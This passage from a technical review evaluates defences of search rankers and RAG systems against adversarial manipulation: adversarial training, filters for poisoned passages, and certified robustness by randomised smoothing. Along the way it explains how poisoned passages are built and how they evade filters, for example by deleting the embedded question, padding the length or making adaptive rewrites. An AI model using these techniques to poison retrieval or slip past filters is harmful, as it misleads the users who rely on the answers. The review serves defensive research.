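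The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. A document in the top ten is also in the top 20, so if both figures described the same attacked documents, the top-20 figure could never be lower than the top-ten figure. It is lower in four of the twelve cells, including the one with the striking rise for collisions. The figures must come from different runs or different documents, or some of them are wrong. The claim that PGD training makes a ranker more vulnerable to collisions therefore rests on weak evidence. The same table better supports a more modest claim, that PGD training helped much less against inserted phrases than against synonyms.

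Training on PAT examples reduced the success of other attacks more than that of PAT itself. In the top-ten test, PAT's successes fell from 12 to 11, while keyword stuffing's fell from 39 to 24 and PRADA's from 33 to 13. PAT rarely succeeded even before this training, which left little room for improvement. Some transfer from PAT to keyword stuffing is plausible because both attacks add text at the start of the document in this experiment.

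Part of the fall in PRADA's success may be unrelated to the defence. PRADA moved documents into the top ten of BGE, which had no defence, in only 35.7% of cases, slightly less often than with the PGD-trained ranker. An attack tuned to one ranker may work less well on another, and retraining produces a different ranker. Separating this effect from real robustness would require tuning the attack to each retrained ranker.

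PGD training also lowered MRR@10 on the clean TREC queries from 87.1 to 82.6 (on a 100-point scale). Liu and colleagues report no score on these queries for the ranker trained on PAT examples.

### Training on several attacks

If one attack teaches the ranker too narrow a lesson, an obvious response is to train on several. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, did this for a dense retriever in a RAG system. They had a language model rewrite correct passages in three ways, by adding false statements, reversing key facts or introducing faulty reasoning. The training loss for each query was

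max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2),

where s is the similarity between query and document, d⁺ is the correct passage and d⁻ is its poisoned version. The loss reaches zero only when the correct passage leads by at least 0.2.

The results were mixed, even though the test attacks used the same three kinds of rewriting as the training. An attack counted as successful if the poisoned passage outranked the correct one and misled the language model. With 10% of the passages poisoned, training reduced the success rate from 10.1% to 7.2%, but with 5% poisoned, the rate rose from 6.1% to 9.1%. The tests contained between 33 and 190 queries open to attack. If the 5% test was the smallest, the rise was from two successful attacks to three. On a medical collection, the trained and untrained retrievers had similar success rates. Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may have overfitted to the three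 kinds of rewriting, and they did not test it against attacks that use the model's gradients.

A defence for AI search engines provides much stronger evidence that training can protect rankers against new attacks. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies generative engine optimisation, which is rewriting a page so that a search engine that answers in prose is more likely to cite it. The rewritten pages keep their facts but gain features such as statistics, citations and an authoritative tone. The researchers trained an add-on for Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, a small re-ranker built on a language model, using only 36 attacked lists from 12 queries and three rewriting methods.

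Their loss has an aim similar to PIAT's. Let r(d) measure how much the add-on promotes or demotes a document relative to the original re-ranker. Training pushes r for the attacked page below r for its original version, and also below r for another relevant page. A further term,

(r(original page) − r(other relevant page))²,

discourages the add-on from changing the order of the two honest pages.

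The test used 616 attacked lists from seven rewriting methods, four of which were not used in training. Each list contained ten pages, and the re-ranker passed the best five to a language model. With GPT-5.5 as that model, the re-ranker alone cut the share of answers that used the attacked page from 45.45% to 10.06%, while the use of honest pages increased slightly. Adding written guidance for the language model lowered the share to 5.03%. Across five language models, the full system reduced the share from 50.32% to 6.20% on average. Protection against two of the unseen methods was about as good as against those used in training, while protection against the other two varied more but was still substantial.

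This result suggests that trained defences can work on some attacks they have not seen, but the evidence is limited. The comparison between seen and unseen methods covers the full system, so it does not show how well the re-ranker generalises by itself. All seven methods rewrite pages to suit the preferences of language models, and they may leave similar traces in the text. An unseen method of this kind differs less from the training attacks than phrase insertion differs from synonym substitution. The attackers also did not adapt their pages to the new re-ranker.

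Training on attacked documents might also lower the rank of honest publishers who use the same rewriting tools to make accurate pages clearer. Li and colleagues point out that optimisation and manipulation use the same methods and differ only in intent, and their training examples label rewritten pages as attacks even though the facts are unchanged. The honest pages in the test had not been rewritten with any of the seven methods, so the experiment does not measure how often honest publishers would lose rank, which a search company would need to know.

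## Filters that detect manipulated documents

A filter tries to remove manipulated documents without changing the ranker. In the passport example, the ranker might still give the reworded courier advertisement a score of 0.86, but the page would not appear in the results if a filter had discarded it. In web search, the filter can check the first-stage candidates before re-ranking, and in a RAG system it checks the retrieved documents before they go to the language model.

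Most filters give each document a suspicion score and discard those that score above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of manipulated documents that get through, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmanipulated documents that the filter discards. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate, so a miss rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

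### How filters score documents

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n words it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ)),

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gives to word i after the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1 in 40, the perplexity is 40. Awkward synonyms and strings of keywords are hard to predict, which pushes the figure up. A defender can set the threshold from honest documents alone, for example at the value that 99% of them stay below, and should then lose about 1% of honest pages.

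A spam score rises when a few terms, particularly query terms, make up an unusually large share of the text. The spam detector in the PRADA experiments works this way. A linguistic acceptability filter scores documents with a model trained on sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and discards documents with low scores.

A classifier learns from original and manipulated documents. It outputs the probability that a document is manipulated, and the usual threshold is 0.5.

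Clustering compares the retrieved documents with one another, because an attacker who plants several passages making the same false claim creates a group of unusually similar texts. TrustRAG, a defence for RAG systems, groups the passages by their vectors and discards groups whose similarity exceeds fixed cut-offs. RAGDefender also groups the passages, then estimates how many are poisoned and discards that many. ReliabilityRAG instead looks for contradictions between documents, and it offers a robustness certificate.

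### Attacks the detector has not seen

In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) built the first benchmark for detecting ranking attacks. They altered MS MARCO passages with the PRADA synonym attack, PAT's trigger phrases and IDEM, which inserts a generated sentence linking the passage to the query. They kept only the altered passages that had risen in the ranking, 10,065 of them in the test set, and paired each with its original so that guessing would be right half the time.

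Perplexity, spam scores and acceptability did poorly, with accuracies of 61.4%, 59.2% and 73.1%, even after the researchers tuned the thresholds on all three attacks. Perplexity caught 76.4% of the PRADA passages but only 27.6% of the IDEM ones, whose added sentences are fluent. The spam score caught only 25.8% of the PRADA passages but 68.9% of the IDEM ones.

Trained classifiers were nearly perfect at detecting the attacks in their training data but almost useless against others. The table shows the percentage of manipulated passages caught by a classifier that was built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and given only the document's text.

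| Trained on | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 99.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| PAT | 11.6 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| IDEM | 2.2 | 11.7 | 96.1 |
| All three | 99.6 | 99.9 | 93.6 |

The classifier trained on PRADA passages missed all 3,472 IDEM passages. The acceptability model was trained without any attack examples, yet it did better overall than any classifier trained on PRADA or PAT alone, but it also flagged about a quarter of the unaltered passages.

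Chen and colleagues also tested how such errors affect search results. They placed up to three manipulated passages among the 1,000 candidates for each query, which lowered MRR@10 from 0.392 to 0.360. Filtering by perplexity lowered it further, to 0.273, and filtering by spam score lowered it to 0.122. The spam filter discarded about 30% of unaltered passages but an average of 0.74 relevant passages per query, in a collection that marks only about one passage per query as relevant. It probably discarded so many relevant passages because they tend to contain the query's words. When the researchers tuned the thresholds to protect MRR@10 instead, all three filters discarded almost nothing.

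Only the classifiers given the document without the query helped, restoring MRR@10 to about 0.385. Adding the query raised the RoBERTa classifier's accuracy from 98.4% to 99.2% but cut MRR@10 to 0.345, which is worse than not filtering. Chen and colleagues conclude that, with the query added, the classifier used relevance itself as a sign of manipulation.

### Poison that contains the question

The classifiers in that benchmark failed on new attacks because they had learned to recognise particular attack methods. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found a similar weakness in filters for RAG systems and traced much of it to the code of PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack. PoisonedRAG plants five passages for each target question, all supporting the same false answer, and its code puts the question word for word at the front of each passage. A filter can therefore do well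 on these passages by detecting the question rather than the false claim.

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of RAG defences. In eight, they could verify that the poison contained the target question word for word. Another five used poison with a different giveaway, such as repeated text or unusual length. In one of these five, every honest passage had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so counting words separated them almost perfectly. Two evaluations used poison built in other ways, and the remaining six did not publish enough information to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses.

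The main experiment used the passages released with PoisonedRAG for Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and tested them with and without the question at the front. Deleting the question left the false claim intact, and 93% of the passages still appeared among the ten candidates for their question, compared with 99% before.

The deletion raised the miss rate of RAGuard, a filter by Cheng and colleagues, from 0.191 to 0.763, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 0.06. This RAGuard is separate from the training method of the same name described earlier. It measures how much the two halves of a passage differ in predictability and how similar the passage is to the question, and discards passages with extreme values.

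Without the question, RAGuard's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) fell from 0.953 to 0.758. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means the filter scores every poisoned document above every honest one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. RAGuard was therefore much worse at telling the two kinds of document apart, whatever the threshold.

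For comparison, the researchers tested a rule that checks whether the target question appears in the passage. It caught all of the original poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean ones, beating RAGuard on both measures. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a filter can recognise poisoned passages in general.

TrustRAG's clustering stage held up much better, and its miss rate rose only from 0.000 to 0.070. Clustering detects similarity among passages, and the five passages for each question still resembled one another after the edit. But this similarity, too, comes from how PoisonedRAG constructs its poisoned passages, and some later attacks need only one passage.

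TrustRAG can also leave the language model with no documents to answer from, even when its detection counts as excellent. In a run of its released code with the question in place, the top five results were all poison for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG discarded all the results for 84.

In the same test, deleting the question reduced the average number of poisoned passages in the top five from 4.79 to 2.40 per question. But TrustRAG then removed a smaller share of the poisoned passages that were retrieved, 85.0% compared with 99.0% before the deletion.

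### Length and the choice of threshold

In a second experiment, on a collection of medical abstracts, length revealed the poisoned passages. Their median length was 42 words, and all were shorter than the normal range for honest passages. Kumar and Sahaym lengthened them to match, once with ordinary prose from the collection and once with the same kind of prose in scrambled word order, and kept the target question in the text. The table gives miss rates for both experiments.

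| Filter | General, question included | General, question deleted | Medical, original length | Medical, ordinary prose added | Medical, scrambled prose added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.062 | 0.361 | 0.000 |
| RAGuard | 0.191 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 0.519 | 0.000 |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| RAGDefender | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.000 | 0.405 | 0.151 |
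| Check for the question | 0.000 | 0.882 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

TrustRAG had worked well when the question was deleted, but its miss rate rose from 0.000 to 0.827 when the added text was scrambled, probably because the extra text made the poisoned passages less similar to each other. Perplexity and RAGuard caught all the scrambled passages because jumbled words are hard to predict. Adding ordinary prose made the poisoned passages look more natural and so harder for these two filters to catch.

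Running several filters together would help against some of these edits. For example, RAGuard would catch the scrambled passages that TrustRAG missed. But when the poisoned passages were written in ordinary prose, RAGuard missed 51.9% of them and TrustRAG missed 78.1%. These shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the poisoned passages must have passed both filters.

Kumar and Sahaym also trained their own scorer. When they added scrambled prose, its AUROC was still 0.953, but its miss rate at the threshold in use was 0.986. To see how this can happen, suppose a filter discards anything above 0.5, honest pages score between 0.05 and 0.20, and two poisoned pages score 0.90 and 0.95. An edit then lowers the poisoned pages to 0.30 and 0.40. The AUROC stays at 1 because both poisoned pages still score higher than every honest page, but the filter now misses both.

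A threshold of 0.25 would repair the filter in this example if the defender knew that the scores had shifted. In the real experiment, a threshold that allowed 5% false positives would have reduced the miss rate from 0.986 to 0.321. Changing the threshold can't help when an edit stops the scorer from ranking poisoned and clean passages differently. When both the question and the length difference were removed from the medical poison, the scorer's AUROC was 0.503. That edit also weakened the attack, since only 18% of the poisoned passages were still retrieved.

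Fixed thresholds also behave differently from one collection to another. TrustRAG's clustering stage wrongly discarded 1.4% of honest passages in the medical collection and 66.5% in a financial one. It missed less than 1% of the poisoned passages in both, so the miss rates alone would not reveal this difference.

The study is small, covering four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with 40 evaluation questions for each, one small retriever and no re-ranker. The thresholds were fitted on 20 further questions per collection. Those for perplexity and RAGuard are based on at most 200 unpoisoned passages, so a cut-off at the 99th percentile depends on one or two unusual texts. RAGuard and most of the other filters are re-implementations. Kumar and Sahaym generated the poison themselves from published templates, except in the PoisonedRAG test on Natural Questions, and this may make it easier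 to detect than an attacker's own text.

They also propose a way to predict which benchmarks will be too easy, using the share of poisoned passages that contain the question and the share whose length is normal for the collection. The prediction was in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and filter. It may be useful as a warning about a benchmark, but it can't predict how a particular filter will perform. The RAGuard result doesn't depend on it, because that experiment compares the same passages with and without the question. The exact miss rates could change in a larger test, but a few unlucky questions can't explain a rise from 0.191 to 0.763.

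The failures in both studies have a common cause. Researchers usually generate a benchmark's manipulated documents with one or a few procedures, which leave shared traits in the text. A filter trained or tuned on these documents comes to rely on whatever traits separate them from unmanipulated ones, whether or not the attack depends on those traits. An attacker can then remove the traits and keep the payload, which is the false claim or promotional text that the attack exists to deliver, although the document may become harder to retrieve. A filter is more likely to keep working if it detects something the attack needs.

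### Attackers who know about the filter

Kumar and Sahaym tested their own scorer against an adaptive attacker, who could check whether the scorer admitted a document and then revise it. With at most 500 checks per document, the attacker got 97.7% of the poisoned documents past the scorer. Kumar and Sahaym therefore do not recommend the scorer as a defence.

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a filter with a search for further evidence. The filter uses the BM25 formula to score how many of the question's words each retrieved document contains, and keeps documents that score between −1.5 and 2.0. The language model then answers the question from each remaining document separately. For each candidate answer, the system searches for further evidence, excluding documents it has already used. It bases the final answer on that evidence and on what the language model learned in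 training.

The upper limit is meant to catch documents stuffed with the question's words. Wei and colleagues say the lower limit removes documents with too few of them, but under their formula a document with none of these words scores 0, well inside the permitted range. A score can fall below zero only if some words have negative weights. Standard BM25 gives negative weights to words that occur in more than half of the documents used to set the weights, which here are just the five retrieved ones. The lower limit may therefore be removing documents that share the question's words with most of the others, as several poisoned passages containing the same question would. If so, part of the filter's success depends on the giveaway that Kumar and Sahaym identified.

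In the adaptive test, the attacker knew both limits and could make up to ten rewrites per question, spread over five poisoned documents. Across 100 questions, the average number of poisoned documents that passed the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 per question. The later steps prevented most of the harm from this increase. The share of questions answered with the attacker's false answer rose from 20% to 27%, and the share answered correctly fell from 56% to 51%. Wei and colleagues did not test an attacker who can learn from the system's final answers or who coordinates documents to influence the second search as well.

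Some defences use signals from inside a model instead of features of the text. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) looks for passages whose match with the question is fragile. It repeatedly hides a random tenth of a passage's words and switches off random parts of the retriever. Each time, it calculates a gradient, which shows how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the retriever's parameters. If the gradients vary widely between trials, the match probably depends on a few particular words. *ProGRank* is a re-ranker, so it lowers the scores of such passages without deleting them.

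This approach suits poisoned text that an attacker has optimised word by word against a retriever. A fluently written false passage may match the question as stably as a genuine one, and Yin and colleagues do not assume that all poisoned text is unstable. The gradient signal also depends on how the attacker produced the text, so it may miss passages written without optimisation, although these may be harder to retrieve.

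Yin and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers on three question collections were the ones the attacker wanted. They report that without a defence, 76% to 91% of answers were, and with ProGRank, none were. When attacks were designed to evade ProGRank, 1.6% to 3.4% were. But Yin and colleagues do not explain how they built those attacks, so it is hard to know how strong the test was.

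The sample sizes are unclear as well. The experimental design leaves 80 questions per collection for this test, but several standard deviations in the main results are exactly what ten questions would produce. If the success rates of zero also come from ten questions, they do not rule out a true rate of 20%. The method also affected answers when there was no poison. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.440 to 0.304.

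The AV Filter, from *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to detecting something the attack needs. For one poisoned passage among ten to determine the answer, it has to influence the language model more than the unpoisoned passages do. The filter estimates this influence from attention, the weights the model places on each word of its input as it produces each word of its output. It adds up the attention each passage receives and converts the totals into percentages. If the variance of these percentages is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the most attention and repeats the calculation, up to a preset number of removals.

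The threshold is 26.2, one standard deviation above the average variance in a sample of unpoisoned result sets. If one of ten passages receives 20% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, the variance is about 11 and the filter removes nothing. At 40%, the variance is 100 and the filter removes that passage.

When one passage in ten was poisoned, the filter reduced the average success rate of existing attacks to between 4.8% and 6.6% on three question collections. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the false text twice in some of the poisoned passages, which might have attracted extra attention. But repetition cannot fully explain the filter's success, because it also worked against passages that contained a planted instruction without this repetition, reducing the attack's success rate from 88.2% to 5.0% in one test.

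Choudhary and colleagues list four conditions for the filter to be reliable:

- Poisoned passages must be a minority of those retrieved.
- The honest passages must agree on the answer, and at least two must support it.
- The defender must have access to attention weights, either from the language model itself or from an open model standing in for it.
- The attack must aim at a particular false answer.

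The second condition is a serious restriction for obscure questions. If only one honest passage contains the answer, that passage may receive the most attention, and the filter may remove it.

In the adaptive test, the researchers searched for poisoned passages that would produce the false answer without attracting unusual attention. These attacks succeeded on 22% of questions on average and 35% in the worst case, which is only seven successes because each setting had 20 questions. The researchers also favoured questions on which earlier attacks had succeeded against an undefended system, so these rates are hard to compare with the 4.8% to 6.6% for existing attacks.

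Evading this filter took far more work than deleting a question. The attacker needed full access to the language model and the exact honest passages that the system would retrieve, and the search took up to about 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) per question. The attacker also faced a trade-off, because reducing a passage's share of the model's attention tended to make it less likely to produce the false answer.

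## Certifying a ranking by random synonym substitution

CertDR, by Wu and colleagues, was the first certified defence for text ranking. It protects the top K results against any replacement of words with listed synonyms. The ranker scores many copies of each document, with words randomly replaced by synonyms, and the system sorts documents by their average scores.

### Randomised smoothing

CertDR is a form of randomised smoothing, which began in image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to a picture many times and return the class that an ordinary image classifier chooses most often. An attacker's small change to the picture shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so most copies of the attacked picture could also have come from the original, and the classifier would label them the same either way.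 The attacker can therefore change each class's share of the votes only by a limited amount, and a class with a large enough lead is certain to keep it.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier classified 67% of unattacked test pictures correctly. For 49%, it was correct and no change of up to about half the brightness range of one pixel, or an equivalent amount spread over many pixels, could alter its answer. The proof uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works for a network of any size or design. The drawback is that nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so the defender has to estimate them from a sample of noisy copies.

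This kind of noise adds small numbers to pixel values, which does not work for words. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaced it with random synonym substitution and certified text classifiers. On film reviews, an attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary BERT classifier from 91% to 20.1%. The smoothed version classified 87.35% of reviews correctly with a guarantee that no combination of listed synonyms could change the answer. *CluCERT* (2025) later applied the same approach to large language models. Wu and colleagues adapted SAFER's theorem to ranking by averaging relevance scores instead of counting votes.

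### The two word tables

For each word w, CertDR's synonym table lists the set S_w of words that the attacker may substitute for w, including w itself. The perturbation table lists the set T_w of words from which the system draws random replacements for w.

Ye and colleagues build both tables from word vectors, which they first adjust so that words with opposite meanings lie far apart. They count two words as synonyms if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. For the perturbation table, they link each word to its synonyms, those words to their own synonyms, and so on. T_w is the 100 words in the resulting group that are closest to w, or the whole group if it has fewer than 100 words.

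In a group of fewer than 100 words, every word has the same perturbation set. If the attacker replaces one of these words with a synonym, the system still draws its random replacements from the same set, so the average score does not change. The certificate depends heavily on such words.

Long chains of synonyms can also make a random copy mean something quite different from the original. For example, "fast" might lead to "quick", then "prompt", then "punctual". *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) criticises SAFER for forcing unrelated words together in this way, and reports that, in one comparison, SAFER's accuracy on clean text fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased.

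The size of the perturbation sets controls this trade-off. With a small network and sets of at most 20 words, Ye and colleagues measured 88.5% accuracy on clean film reviews but could certify only 65.6%. Sets of up to 100 words raised the certified share to 81.2% and barely affected clean accuracy. With sets of up to 1,000 words, clean accuracy fell to 67.5% and the certified share to 65.1%.

### How far an attack can raise the average

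Let f(q, d) be the original ranker's score for document d and query q, between 0 and 1. The smoothed score is

f̄(q, d) = the average of f(q, R) over all random copies R of d,

where each word w of a copy comes from T_w, with every word in the set equally likely.

Suppose the courier advertisement has one replaceable word, "fast", and T_fast contains ten words. The ten possible copies have an average score of 0.31, so their scores add up to 3.1. The attacker changes "fast" to "rapid", whose set also has ten words, nine of them also in T_fast. Nine of the ten copies are therefore unchanged, and their scores add up to at most 3.1. The one new copy can score at most 1, so the new average is at most (3.1 + 1) / 10 = 0.41, a rise of at most 0.10.

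The general result needs a measure of how much the sets share. The overlap of a word is

o_w = the smallest value of |T_w ∩ T_w′| / |T_w| over all w′ in S_w,

where the vertical bars count the words in a set. If "rapid" is the worst case for "fast", the overlap of "fast" is 0.9.

When the attacker changes several words, a copy of the attacked document is also a possible copy of the original only if every word in it could have come from the original's sets. The system draws each word independently, so the overlaps multiply. The share of new copies is then at most

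o_d = 1 − the product of o_w over all words in the document.

This is the document's penalty. Words without synonyms have an overlap of 1, so they add nothing to it. If the attacker may change only a limited number of words, the product includes only that many overlaps, starting with the smallest. Wu and colleagues assumed the hardest case, that the attacker may change every word.

Their main theorem is

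f̄(q, d′) ≤ min(f̄(q, d) + o_d, 1), for every d′ in S(d).

The reasoning is the same as for one word. Copies common to both documents contribute at most the old average to the new one, because both averages divide by the same number of copies. New copies make up at most a share o_d of the total and each scores at most 1, so they add at most o_d. The published proof of the same limit is longer and uses Lagrange multipliers to find the scoring function that maximises the attacker's gain.

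### What the tightness result means

Wu and colleagues also prove that the limit is tight. For any document and any average score, some ranker has that average on the original's copies and reaches the limit exactly after the attack. In the example, such a ranker gives 0 to the one copy the attack removes and 1 to the one it adds. A defender who knows only the average of 0.31 cannot rule out such a ranker, so no proof based on that average alone can give a limit below 0.41.

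The printed tightness proof has a minor error in the case of documents with high scores, where it requires a set of shared copies larger than the number available. Choosing the set from all of the original's copies fixes the error, so the theorem still holds.

A real ranker is unlikely to behave like this worst case, because it usually gives similar scores to texts that differ by one synonym. Many lists without a certificate are therefore probably safe from synonym attacks. To prove that such a list is safe, the defender would have to use more information about the ranker, such as a limit on how much one word can change its score.

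### From one document to a ranked list

To certify a ranked list, Wu and colleagues apply this limit to every document below position K. The list passes if

f̄(q, d_K) − f̄(q, d_K+1) > the largest o_d among the documents below position K,

where d_K and d_K+1 are the documents at positions K and K + 1. This test needs only one gap and one penalty per list. SAFER has to subtract its penalty twice, because changing a text can lower the score of the right class and raise that of a wrong one. In ranking, the attacker edits the lower document, and the score of the one at position K stays the same.

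If we treat the invented scores in the passport example as smoothed scores and set K = 3, the gap between page C (0.70) and page D (0.52) is 0.18. The table shows the penalty for different numbers of replaceable words, assuming every word has the same overlap.

| Replaceable words | Penalty, overlap 0.9 | Penalty, overlap 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
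| 20 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 58 | 0.998 | 0.44 |

At an overlap of 0.9, the list passes if pages D and E have one replaceable word each, but fails if either has two. If all 58 words of an average MS MARCO passage were replaceable with an overlap of 0.9, the penalty would be 0.998, and certification would require one document to score almost 1 and the next almost 0. Even if the sets shared 99 of 100 words, the penalty would be 0.44. Long passages can pass only if most of their words have an overlap of exactly 1, because the words either have no synonyms or belong to small groups.

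The gaps in a list are also limited, because they add up to the difference between the first and last scores, which is at most 1. If the largest penalty is 0.41 at every cut-off, at most two values of K can pass, however good the ranker is. A classifier with two classes has only one gap, which can be close to 1. This difference probably explains much of why Wu and colleagues certified far fewer rankings than Ye and colleagues certified film reviews. Wu and colleagues suggest that ranking is more complex and that a guarantee for a whole list is more demanding.

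Sampling makes the test stricter. Wu and colleagues estimated each average from 1,000 copies and allowed for an error of 0.086, so the gap must exceed the penalty by at least that much. In the passport example, the list with one replaceable word per page now fails, because its gap of 0.18 is less than the penalty of 0.10 plus 0.086. Even if every penalty were zero, at most 11 cut-offs in a list could pass.

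The allowance may itself be too small. It matches SAFER's formula,

2 √((log(1/δ) + log m) / 2n),

with n = 1,000 copies, an accepted error rate of δ = 0.05 and m = 2 averages. But the system also uses estimates to decide which of the 100 candidates are at positions K and K + 1. Allowing for errors in all 100 averages would raise the figure to 0.123.

An error rate of 5% per list is also high for a test on 200 queries. If no list were robust, it would allow about ten false certificates in the worst case. The real number is probably much lower, because the formula has to hold for any ranker and usually overstates the error.

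In another respect, the test is stricter than it needs to be, because it combines the highest score below the cut-off with the largest penalty, even when these belong to different documents. Suppose page D has a penalty of 0.05 and page E, which scores 0.31, has a penalty of 0.30. The test fails because the gap between pages C and D, 0.18, is less than 0.30. But the theorem limits page D to 0.57 and page E to 0.61, both below page C's 0.70. Checking each document separately would certify this list, and the system already needs every document's average to produce the ranking.

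### Results on 200 queries per collection

Wu and colleagues tested CertDR on 200 queries from each of two MS MARCO collections, one of passages and one of whole documents averaging 1,129 words. Each list had 100 candidates. The table gives the CRQ, the percentage of queries with a certificate.

| K | BERT, documents | BM25, documents | BERT, passages | BM25, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
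| 3 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 3.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

BERT's best result in the table is 15.5%, or 31 of 200 queries. At K = 10, the size of a typical first page of results, CertDR certified 6 queries on documents and 19 on passages.

Training probably contributes to the decline at larger K. The ranker learns from random copies with the loss

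max(0, 1 − f(q, d⁺) + f(q, d⁻)),

where d⁺ is a copy of a relevant document and d⁻ a copy of an irrelevant one. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, this loss reaches zero only when the relevant copy scores 1 and the irrelevant one 0. Training therefore tends to open one large gap, just below the relevant documents, and MS MARCO marks only about one passage per query as relevant. Further down, the scores crowd together near zero.

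The rate does not have to fall steadily, because at each cut-off it depends on the gap there. On passages, BERT's CRQ was 7.5% at K = 4 but 15.0% at K = 5. Wu and colleagues found that synonym substitution could often raise the fifth passage into the top four, but could not easily raise lower passages into the top five.

They also suggest that BM25 is more robust than neural rankers at large K because it relies on word statistics. The evidence is thin, since a CRQ of 0.5% corresponds to a single query. Comparisons between rankers also depend on how each one's scores are converted to the range from 0 to 1, because a conversion can widen some gaps between scores and narrow others without changing their order.

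Smoothing made ordinary search results worse. On documents, clean MRR@10 fell from 0.4428 for the original BERT ranker to 0.3635 for the smoothed one, a loss of 18%. Without training on random copies, the smoothed ranker's score fell to 0.2259, about half the original value. The loss on passages was similar in the PIAT experiments, while Liu and colleagues reported a loss of roughly 3% to 5%.

### The comparison with data augmentation

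Wu and colleagues also compared CertDR with the data augmentation described earlier, which trains the model on copies with randomly substituted synonyms. They attacked both with PRADA and counted any rise in rank as a successful attack.

| Collection | No defence | Data augmentation | CertDR, certified queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 96.7% | 57.0% | 40.0% |
| Passages | 91.4% | 64.6% | 57.4% |

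The paper concludes that CertDR gives better protection, but its figures for CertDR cover only certified lists, while those for data augmentation cover all the test queries. For documents, the certificate was for K = 10, so the 40.0% comes from six queries. Because each query counts equally, the average would have been almost 17 points higher if every attack on one of the six lists had succeeded instead of none. That is the whole difference between the two defences. The passage result used K = 5 and comes from about 30 queries.

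The certified lists may also be easier to defend. A list is certified only if the documents below the cut-off have small penalties, which favours documents with few replaceable words. PRADA has fewer useful changes to make to such documents, whatever the ranker. A fair test would use the same six lists to attack the ranker trained with data augmentation. Because CertDR also trains on random copies, this comparison would also show how much of its protection comes from averaging.

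The 40.0% figure counts every rise in rank, whereas the certificate rules out only entry into the top ten, so the figure does not contradict the proof. The comparison does not report how many attacked documents entered the top ten, which would have tested the guarantee directly.

### Why Wu and colleagues did not use interval bounds

The main alternative to smoothing in 2022 was interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates limits on a network's output one layer at a time, without sampling. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) introduced IBP for text.

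The method finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the vectors of all the words the attacker may use at one position. These limits form a box that contains every permitted word. The method then works out the lowest and highest possible result of each calculation in the network from the limits on its inputs. If the lowest possible score of the right class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no synonym attack can succeed.

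The limits from interval bound propagation (IBP) are always valid, but they are often too wide. Suppose a word and its only synonym have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). IBP encloses them in a box that runs from 0 to 1 in both directions, so the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are not words. If the network adds the two coordinates, the true result is 1 for both words, but IBP gives a range from 0 to 2. Later layers widen the range further. If each layer doubled the width, the range would be 4,096 times as wide after the 12 layers of the standard BERT model.

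Jia and colleagues controlled this by using small networks and training them to keep the ranges narrow. The median film review in their tests had 10³¹ possible versions. Under attack, accuracy was 75% with this training, 35% with data augmentation and 8% with ordinary training.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports no usable result for interval bound propagation (IBP) on BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. IBP for synonyms also needs one vector per word, but BERT splits many words into smaller pieces, and a synonym may have a different number of pieces. Smoothing avoids both problems because it treats the ranker as a black box. On a small network that suited both methods, SAFER certified 81.2% of film reviews and IBP 79.7%, so SAFER's main advantage was that it could use BERT.

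Methods that calculate limits have improved since then. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) presents a method that finds tighter limits for the multiplications inside transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. On six-layer networks, it proved robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. But the experiments altered only one word of a text at a time, and the paper describes transformer verification as still at "a very early stage".

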